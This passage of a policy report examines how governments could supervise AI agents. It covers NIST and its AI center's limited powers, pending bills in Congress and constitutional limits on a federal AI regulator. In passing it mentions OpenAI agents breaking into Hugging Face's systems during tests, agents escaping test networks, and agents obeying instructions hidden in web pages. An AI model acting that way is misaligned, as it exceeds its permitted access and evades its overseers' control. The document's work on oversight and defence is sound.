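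British financial law offers a way to deal with shared suppliers. Banks rely on technology companies that bank regulators would not normally oversee. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the financial regulators can then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. A statute for agents could let ministers designate a browser tool, payment connector or agent platform on which many products depend. The European Commission already has a similar power to designate AI models as posing systemic risks, using criteria that include the number of users and access to tools. But designation depends on officials noticing a supplier before it fails, and they could miss a little-known component whose faults would spread just as widely.

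A supervisor has limited control over open-weight models under any choice of perimeter. The supervisor can question the developer that released the model and order it to stop distributing the file, but the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Somebody who runs an agent for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act. EU legislators recognised part of the problem when they banned systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. They expect a provider to make only corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source.

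ControlAI would require cloud services and data centres above a certain capacity to hold a licence and verify their customers' identities. This could help officials find a person who runs a large number of agents on rented machines, but not one who uses a computer at home. For that case, the statute would have to rely on the services that the agent contacts, such as banks, email companies and online shops. It could require them to report suspicious agents or refuse them payments, even when nobody knows who is running the agents.

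### A minimum package and a fuller one

A minimal statute for supervising AI agents could begin with the developers of the most capable models and the largest agent platforms. They would have to notify the supervisor, meet a general duty to control foreseeable risks, and supply information and access on demand, including logs. The supervisor could order corrections, temporarily suspend an agent's functions and fine companies that refused to comply. It would have to keep companies' secrets, and a court could review its decisions. The supervisor would need the power to demand information before there is evidence of a breach, because otherwise it could only enforce the rules after the event. It would also need the power to order corrections, since an institute with better access still couldn't require companies to fix the problems it found.

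Separate powers to test models and commission expert reviews would be useful from the start, but the supervisor could do some of this work through its right of access. It could also use its information power to request regular incident figures until the legislature created a reporting duty. Excluding the platforms would simplify the statute, but the supervisor would oversee model development and have only indirect control over agents in use.

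A fuller statute would add a register based on what agents can do, incident reports from the businesses that use them, and expert reviews paid for by the companies under review. Ministers could designate some tool suppliers as critical, and the supervisor could run joint investigations with financial and data protection authorities. A travel agency with one AI agent might still only have to keep records, report serious failures and switch the agent off when the supervisor tells it to.

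## The US center and the limits of NIST's statute

American law gives the US center none of the powers in that minimum package. The center is part of NIST, which Congress set up to measure things and help industry. Any power to supervise AI companies would have to come from a new act or another law that already applies to them.

NIST's main governing provision, the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), describes it as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". Its 13 functions include keeping the national standards of measurement, developing ways to test equipment and systems, and advising government and industry on technical problems. NIST also works with companies on "voluntary consensus standards", which are technical rules that interested parties agree on and nobody is required to follow. The provision also lists 32 permitted activities,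 including studying how computer systems control machinery. The last item lets the director add activities "similar to those specified", but fining a software company would probably not qualify, because the specified activities are technical services and research, such as calibrating instruments and selling reference materials.

Congress added a section on AI to NIST's statute in January 2021. It requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI, including standards for detecting bias. NIST may also develop benchmarks, research ways to audit AI systems, and build testbeds, which are controlled settings for studying how a system fails or could be attacked. The research can cover connections between systems, so NIST has ample authority to study a shopping agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. But it cannot compel the agent's developer to provide the agent, its logs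 or access to the people who built it.

The same section required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and guidance on voluntary data sharing between companies and federal agencies. The section imposes duties only on NIST. Neither provision lets NIST make binding rules for AI companies, compel them to submit to tests or penalise them.

### A center that Congress did not create

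Neither provision mentions the center. Secretary Lutnick announced its reform into CAISI in 2025 "under the direction of President Trump" (NIST, 2025). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no statute lists the center's responsibilities, and no company or federal agency has to listen to it. A later secretary could presumably close it or move its staff to other work without a vote in Congress, although Congress could object when it sets NIST's budget.

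In this way, the center has already lost some of its ability to inform the public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from the department's website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, as Transformer reports. The ban may not have covered foreign models, because NIST still lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that a Chinese company released on 16 June. If an act had required the center to publish its results, officials would have needed a legal reason to stop publication.

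The Commerce Department has compulsory powers, but they belong to parts of the department other than the center. Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic in June, apparently only days after the center had tested the company's technology. Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision. The officials who best understood the model therefore had no formal say in whether the company could keep offering it.

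Some members of Congress want to establish the center in its own statute. That would make it harder to abolish, but if the statute only codified the center's current tasks, companies could still refuse to be tested.

### Research agreements and the consortium

Because the center cannot give orders, it works through agreements. NIST's statute allows it to enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced such an agreement with the center in February 2025. The agreement's first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out after the center's latest name change, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

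DualChem has 600 questions that a person might ask for good or bad reasons, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and Scale kept them from developers so that nobody could train a model on the answers. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use. The government, which chose chemistry as the subject, can now run the test on any model it can obtain. But the agreement binds only Scale and the government, not the developers whose models will be tested.

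NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, founded in 2024 to advise it on measuring AI safety. Membership has grown from about 200 to about 280. In 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and divided its work among six task groups, including ones on testing and on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This makes it hard to tell whether the consortium has achieved much. It may help NIST find out what developers can realistically measure, but membership is voluntary and gives NIST no authority over members' products.

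NIST continues its own testing alongside these arrangements. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

### Compulsory powers over building failures

NIST has compulsory powers when it investigates building failures. Congress granted them after the attacks of September 2001. Investigators of the World Trade Center collapse had told a House committee that confusion among officials and restrictions on information had held them back, according to Building Design+Construction's *Congress hears findings, but more answers sought*. The new powers were modeled on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

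The *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) allows NIST's director to send a team after a building failure that killed many people or could have. The team should arrive within 48 hours where practicable, and must include outside experts as well as NIST staff. It may enter the site, inspect records, and test or remove materials. The director can subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. If somebody disobeys, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. But the Act does not authorize NIST to make anyone adopt a building standard.

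NIST's teams also do not assign blame. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Construction Safety Teams* (2003), NIST leaves it to enforcement authorities to decide whether a building broke the local code and who was culpable. If the Attorney General notifies NIST that a crime may have caused the failure, the team must give way to law enforcement. The U.S. Code's *Structural failures* bars the use of any part of a team's report as evidence in a suit for damages. This may encourage engineers and owners to speak more freely, but it does not give them immunity. NIST must still hand over any evidence of a crime, and victims can sue using other evidence.

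The investigations have changed building practice without NIST issuing any orders. ANSI's *NIST Champlain Towers Investigation Brings Building Safety Standards into Focus* (2025) credits the World Trade Center investigation with more than 40 changes to the International Building Code. These investigations are thorough but slow. Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Florida, partly collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST's team examined two dozen possible explanations, interviewed survivors, and built and tested copies of parts of the building. It concluded that two connections between garage columns and the pool deck had failed about three weeks before the collapse, and that the building had too little spare strength from the start. NIST (2026) released these findings almost exactly five years after the collapse, and the final report and its recommendations are still to come.

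### Could NIST investigate AI incidents the same way?

An act modelled on the construction law could give NIST an investigative role without making it a regulator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a team formed under such an act could have subpoenaed both companies' logs and questioned engineers under oath. It could then have published an account of the technical causes and left liability to others. The center can do much less by agreement, since a company under investigation has the most reason to withhold records.

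Congress would need to change the conditions for sending a team. The construction law requires a building failure and either many deaths or a serious danger of them. It might conceivably already cover a failure by an AI agent running a tower's ventilation or fire system, because NIST's rules count faults in building control systems. But it would not cover an agent that stole data or escaped from a company's test network. A new act could base the conditions on the number of systems compromised, the money lost or the danger that a developer had lost control. It would also need to require that incidents be reported, because an agent's escape is much harder to notice than a tower's collapse.

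Evidence about an AI agent may also disappear sooner than the debris of a collapsed building, because a company may delete the agent's logs on a schedule, retrain the model or change the tools it uses. Investigators would need the power to make the company preserve logs and a copy of the agent as soon as they learned of an incident. They would also have to work faster than a team investigating a building failure. In its rules, NIST expects an investigation to last from a few months to a few years, by which time the company may have replaced the agent several times. Preliminary findings published within weeks would often be more useful to other developers than a complete explanation published later.

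NIST's rules also anticipate sending a team about once a year or less. AI incidents could be much more frequent, so investigators would have to choose a few that other developers could learn from. There would also be fewer bodies to act on their recommendations. In construction, private bodies revise model codes, and state and local authorities adopt and enforce them. AI agents have no comparable system of codes and inspectors, so carrying out the recommendations might depend on the goodwill of the same developers, as voluntary testing does today.

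### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Joe Biden tried to get information from developers under an existing law. His executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information about AI models with civilian and military uses, and about large computer clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explains that the department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and that the bureau proposed requiring quarterly reports.

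Officials would have learned from the reports about safety concerns and about activities whose products they might want to keep from China. This departed from voluntary testing because an existing statute gave the government a power to compel that NIST lacked. But the Act's connection to defence makes it a better basis for questions about training powerful models than for questions about a travel agency's AI booking agent that leaks data.

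Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the order has since been repealed. The repeal also ended the instruction to collect the reports. Another president could try the same route under the Defense Production Act for as long as Congress keeps that law in force. But the next president could cancel the duty again, which makes such an order a poor basis for supervision that depends on watching companies over many years.

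### Would regulation damage industry's trust in NIST?

NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory agency", and many people think its standards work depends on that. Companies send engineers to its meetings and describe weaknesses in their products because NIST cannot punish them for what it learns. If it could, they might send lawyers instead, share only what the law required, and argue for standards that were easy to meet. When NIST published its AI risk framework in 2023, a lawyer named Burt said part of its advantage was being "voluntary, not regulatory" (AIwire, 2023). Lutnick made a similar promise about checks on AI models in May 2025, saying "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

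Congress has accepted a version of this argument for cybersecurity. Under the U.S. Code, no federal, state or local agency may use information that a company gave NIST for its voluntary standards on protecting critical infrastructure to regulate that company. Companies must still make any reports that other laws require. The AI section has no such protection. Developers who share secrets with the center must therefore rely on their agreements and on general confidentiality law, which may make them more nervous about any plan to turn the center into a regulator.

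The opposing argument begins with the legal consequences that voluntary standards already have. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, describes state legislatures pointing AI developers and users towards NIST's risk framework. A company that helps NIST improve the framework may therefore be shaping a standard later used to judge its own conduct under state law. If legal consequences alone destroyed companies' trust in NIST, that trust would already be at risk.

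NIST's construction work also offers some reassurance. Since 2002 it has had the power to issue subpoenas when it investigates building failures, and it still takes part in the private bodies that write building codes. But its teams do not fine anyone, and their reports are not used in damages suits. Companies might well tolerate compulsory investigations on those terms but still become guarded if NIST could punish them.

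The arguments against giving NIST regulatory duties therefore mainly support giving those duties to a separate body. NIST could continue to develop tests and standards, and a regulator could decide which of them companies must meet. But the regulator could not enforce NIST's risk framework as it stands. According to FedScoop, a House task force concluded in 2024 that the framework sets only a "theoretical baseline" and is not a standards document. Someone would first have to turn its general advice into requirements that a company could pass or fail.

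## Bills in Congress to establish or empower a federal AI office

Only Congress can give the US center the lasting powers it lacks, and in 2026 members of both parties proposed several bills on the subject. None had become law by early December. Four would write the center into statute but leave its testing voluntary. Two others would put binding duties on developers of the most capable models but give the new powers to other officials.

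In February, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would have the center write voluntary standards with industry, and would create places to test AI systems at national laboratories (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* in April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

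Three of the other proposals come from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a package of almost 270 pages. Transformer reports that they tried to pass parts of it separately after it met resistance. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) covers the center, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers.

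The American AI Security Act would make the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before their release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk.

| Bill | Sponsors and progress | Body empowered | Duties on developers | Money | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Young and Cantwell; in the Senate since February | US center | None in the sponsors' summary | No sum in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary |
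| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu; House bill of April | US center | None towards the center | $10 million for 2027 | None for refusing the center |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan; still a discussion draft | US center | Publish a risk framework, report incidents, hire a licensed auditor | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Obernolte; House Science Committee approved it in June | US center | None | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | None |
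| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four others; in House committees since July; Trahan is rewriting it | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Commerce Secretary | Similar to the June draft, plus obeying emergency orders | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer and Lawler; in House committees since November | NSA and Commerce Department | Submit covered models for review before release | None reported | None reported |

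### The bill that cleared committee

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June. The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the center inside NIST within 60 days and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Companies could agree to classified or unclassified tests of their most capable systems. The center would also work on defences against hidden instructions that could, for example, make an AI agent forward its user's invoices.

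The bill would give the center more influence inside government. The White House would have to include the center's director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy, and the director could send findings directly to the National Security Council. A guaranteed place in those discussions might have given the center's evaluations more weight when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models, though the director would have had no vote on the outcome.

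The center would also have 180 days to define "covered frontier systems". Trump's June executive order gives the director of the NSA a very similar task, so the government could end up with two definitions.

In other ways the bill would leave the center much as it is. It expressly gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so an administration that wanted to withhold them probably could. The section would expire after five years.

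The committee's main dispute was about money. The bill authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending act. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress had provided up to $10 million. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want the figure to endanger the bill's progress.

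Transformer gives a different account, based on two people familiar with the discussions. They said a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling, which stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. In both accounts, the committee left the higher figure for later.

Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on expert hires. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. The Secretary could hire other staff as needed on ordinary government terms. Fifteen experts might be enough for a laboratory that tests a few models a year. A supervisor would need many more, since the Federal Reserve once assigned about 15 people to a single large bank. The draft Great American AI Act had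 no such limit for the center and would have abolished a similar one for NIST.

### The NSA's 30-day clock

Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and launch plans.

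The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help somebody make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do so, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could then generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government didn't complete the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

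The deadline protects companies from officials who never answer, but it also means that a model could go without its compulsory review if there were too few testers. On 22 September, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them, and the NSA might have had to examine all three at once. Thirty days should be long enough to run existing tests. But a new test can take months to build, as Zero Energy did, so the NSA would need to have its tests ready before the models arrived.

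If the law instead required the NSA's approval for every release, a missed deadline would not let a dangerous model through. But officials could block a product by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to challenge. The bill's sponsors accepted the risk that a dangerous model could be released because the NSA missed a deadline, which makes the agency's staffing almost as important as its legal powers.

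A review before release would also miss some accidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were running in internal tests, before any release that would have triggered a review. The NSA might also have no role if another company later connected a released model to a browser and a payment account. That would depend on how the regulations defined a covered model and a substantial modification.

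### Why the center ends up without powers

The Great American AI Act draft came closest to making the center a regulator. Large developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the center's director within 15 days of discovering them. They would also have had to hire private auditors licensed by the center. The center would have read the auditors' reports and referred suspected breaches to the Attorney General, who could seek penalties in court. It could also have charged auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs.

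Even so, the draft gave the center no power to demand a model for testing. The center could study AI systems using public information, the auditors' reports and whatever companies volunteered. The draft's section on the center would also have expired after three years, a short time for a body meant to learn about companies over time.

When Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, they gave the center's regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the center. Only developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor for continuing assessments. Smaller developers would have lighter duties.

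The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, which might rule out another export order like the one in June if catastrophic risk was the reason for it.

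These are real supervisory powers, but they would rarely apply to agents in everyday use. The Act covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a travel agency's agent leaked invoices, the harm would fall far short of that. Neither the agency nor the platform that sold it the agent would be covered unless it had trained such a model itself.

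In most of these bills, therefore, the center tests models only with the developer's consent, and other bodies get the compulsory powers. The June draft is an exception for audits and incident reports, but not for testing. The FRONTIER Act also differs, because it relies on private auditors for compulsory assessments and does not require developers to submit their models to a government laboratory.

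Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This explains why he wants the government to do the work, but not why he chose the NSA over the center, which already conducts classified tests. The way the House divides work among its committees may be part of the reason. The Science Committee, which handles NIST, approved a bill about research and voluntary tests. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Gottheimer's bill went to that committee and the Intelligence Committee.

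Some members of the Science Committee have also discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The committee's bill would let the Commerce Secretary study moving the center within the department and recommend any further powers it should have.

The bills could make it harder to combine testing with regulation later. Lieu's bill, the Great American AI Act draft and the AI Security and Innovation Act would stop federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company shares with the center to regulate that company. This might make developers more willing to share information. But if the center learned of a dangerous flaw from a company's confidential records, a regulator would have to find its own evidence before ordering a repair.

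### The dispute over state laws

The most contentious part of these proposals is preemption, which means overriding state laws with federal law. Technology companies want Congress to do this because states have begun to regulate frontier developers. Trahan's summary lists laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois as the FRONTIER Act's main targets.

The industry had already suffered a setback in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. The order is not a statute, however, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy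 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy advocate Alan Butler arguing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says companies need one national standard because states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties. He adds in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that the costs could be especially heavy for small businesses. This argument is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for laws on frontier developers, because few small businesses train frontier models.

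The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still have passed general laws that also affect AI and regulated models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would prevent states from responding to new harms, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

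On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers of both parties, from 42 states, also signed a letter against the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they feared companies would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court. Transformer concluded that the preemption clause left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The same draft would give the center $100 million a year and a new regulatory role.

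The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. That could take a long time, since the bill gives large developers at least a year to publish their risk frameworks.

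On 19 November Trahan proposed to change the clause to set a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. This would address much of the criticism from the states but give the industry less of the uniformity it wants. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law that demands faster incident reports but fewer audits is "more protective".

The powers that the bill leaves to the states may matter more for AI agents in use than the powers it takes away. States could still regulate businesses that deploy AI and people who use it. For example, a state could make rules for a travel agency whose AI agent leaks invoices, while federal officials dealt with the developer of the underlying model.

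### A new Congress in January

Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and sponsors have to reintroduce them. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the Science Committee's unanimous vote will have no formal effect, although members can reuse the text. Until then, the best chance for any of these measures is probably the annual defence bill. Congress used such a bill in January 2021 to give NIST its AI duties, and in November 2026 members of both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the next one.

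*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law granting compulsory powers would therefore need some Republican support even if Trump were willing to sign it. His June order ruled out mandatory licensing under its voluntary framework. In February, his staff called a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and it later died in the state's Senate.

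Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Those additions may please her party, but losing Obernolte would make it harder to find Republican votes. Gottheimer wants the next Congress to consider both security reviews of new models and accountability for rogue AI agents.

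## Constitutional and administrative-law limits on a US AI regulator

If Congress gave the US center compulsory powers, companies would probably challenge them in court. Suppose a short statute let the center demand logs from the largest agent platforms, order a platform to fix a dangerous fault, and fine it for disobeying. The center's director would serve a five-year term, and the president could dismiss the director only for neglect or misconduct.

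Under current law, Congress could probably let the center order companies to fix faults, demand their logs and fine them, but it could not stop the president from firing the director. The power to order fixes is the legally safest of the three if the statute describes it clearly. The power to demand logs depends on how it is worded, and the power to fine is doubtful if the center can collect the fine before a jury trial. A center fully under the president's control could still have strong powers over AI platforms, because the director's job security has little to do with what the center may do to companies.

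### Dismissal of the director

For 90 years Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. In that 1935 case, the Supreme Court held that President Franklin Roosevelt could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, only for reasons the statute allowed. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court refused to extend this protection to an agency with a single head. That ruling alone would invalidate the imagined director's protection.

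Replacing the director with a commission would no longer protect the regulator's leadership from removal at will. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to him and he must be able to remove them at will.

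Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC is an executive agency because it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues them in federal court. The imagined center could hardly enforce its orders without doing at least one of these. Roberts also wrote more broadly that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties.

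The ruling weakens ControlAI's proposal to turn the center into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would run it and serve staggered terms, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The ruling does not forbid such a commission, but the president could now dismiss members from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and stresses that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. An AI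 regulator founded in the 2020s would have no comparable history.

A director who reports to the Commerce Secretary might have a slightly better argument for protection from removal, as an "inferior officer" supervised by someone below the president. *A President Unbound*, a California Law Review critique of the *Slaughter* ruling, notes that in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court let Congress protect an independent counsel who investigated senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* did not directly address inferior officers but cast doubt on the older cases. Even before *Slaughter*, the Court had described the exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. A director who decides which faults the industry must repair makes policy, so the protection would probably fail.

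Congress has more freedom in designing a body that has no executive power. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and quoted an earlier case that treated "investigative and informative" powers as possible aids to legislation. A public laboratory that tested AI agents and reported to Congress might therefore have a director the president could not dismiss.

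Such a laboratory probably could not also compel a platform to hand over its logs, because the same opinion treats investigating companies' compliance with the law as executive work. It almost certainly could not decide on its own to sue a platform that refused. Congress could set up a protected laboratory beside a regulator under presidential control. That would shield the test results from political pressure, but not the regulator's decision whether to act on them.

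Congress can also limit presidential influence through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum for decisions, or a supermajority that would need at least one vote from the minority party. Both options slow an agency down. A president who wanted the agency to do nothing could also dismiss enough members to deny it a quorum. A statute could reduce these problems by letting one commissioner issue a short-term emergency order and requiring a wider vote to extend it.

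#### Control by the president does not remove the powers

If Congress protected the director from dismissal anyway, the courts would probably strike down that clause and leave the rest of the statute in force. Roberts noted that the Court had done so in earlier cases. The center could still demand logs, order repairs and seek fines, but the president could dismiss its director.

The FTC's record shows that presidential control need not make a regulator weak. In September 2025, six months after Trump dismissed its Democratic members, the agency obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon under a law on online subscriptions. The new leadership had inherited the case, which began in 2023, and pursued it to a result.

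A president might use a strong regulator to punish some companies and spare others. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Taking that power back is difficult because a president would probably veto the attempt. Congress could guard against this by making the center's powers expire unless both chambers voted to renew them, but companies might then try to hold out until the powers expired.

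Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a dissent, joined by two colleagues, that the majority had upset more than a century of law and practice. She predicted "chaos" as lower courts worked out which other officials had lost their protection. Anyone drafting an AI statute in the next few years will have to do so before those cases are settled.

### White House review

Even before *Slaughter*, Trump had moved to bring the independent agencies under closer control. Executive Order 14215, signed in February 2025, requires them to send significant draft rules to the White House for review, as ordinary departments have long done. It also forbids executive branch employees from presenting a legal interpretation as the government's position if that interpretation contradicts the president's or the Attorney General's.

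An AI center would gain little freedom by leaving the Commerce Department to become a separate commission. The White House could still delay a rule on how long platforms must keep logs, or ask for changes that the industry wanted. If the Attorney General read the word "platform" narrowly, the commission could not argue for a broader meaning in court.

A clause exempting the center from White House review would be constitutionally doubtful, because the majority in *Slaughter* emphasised the president's "general administrative control" over those who execute the laws. Congress could more safely put the essential duties in the statute and set deadlines for the remaining rules. It could also have the center rely more on orders to individual platforms, since the White House reviews rules of general application but not each enforcement decision.

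Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency also generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. This would cover a request for monthly incident figures from every large platform, but usually not an investigation of a single one. Congress could exempt the center from the requirement.

### Clear authority for important powers

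Courts are suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old or vague law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use the Clean Air Act to reshape how the country generates electricity. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which it rejects an agency's claim to a power of vast "economic and political significance" unless Congress has clearly granted that power (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

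The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property but does not mention tariffs. Six justices held that the law did not authorise the tariffs. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to reach that result. The justices therefore disagree about the doctrine, but an agency with a vague statute can lose under either approach.

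The imagined statute should survive a challenge of this kind, because Congress would have expressly given the center the power to demand logs, order repairs and seek fines. The center would risk losing in court if it read those powers too broadly. It might, for example, cite its power to order repairs as grounds for banning every agent in the country from making payments, or for requiring a licence to sell one. A court could well decide that Congress had meant only repairs to particular products.

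The doctrine is a bigger obstacle to regulating AI without a new statute. A president might try to license developers under the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to seek reports from them. The objections that Roberts and two colleagues raised to the tariffs would apply too, since no president has used the Act for licensing AI developers and the claimed power would be very broad. The same three justices also agreed that the doctrine applies to emergency statutes. Biden's reporting requirement was more modest and would have been easier to defend.

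To reduce the risk, Congress should list each of the center's powers separately, including any power to suspend a single function or a whole product. It should also say whether those powers cover agents that a company uses only internally. Otherwise, a court might hesitate to give the center access to a developer's own research, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

#### Disputes over the meaning of words

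Smaller statutory ambiguities now matter more. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now interpret statutes for themselves.

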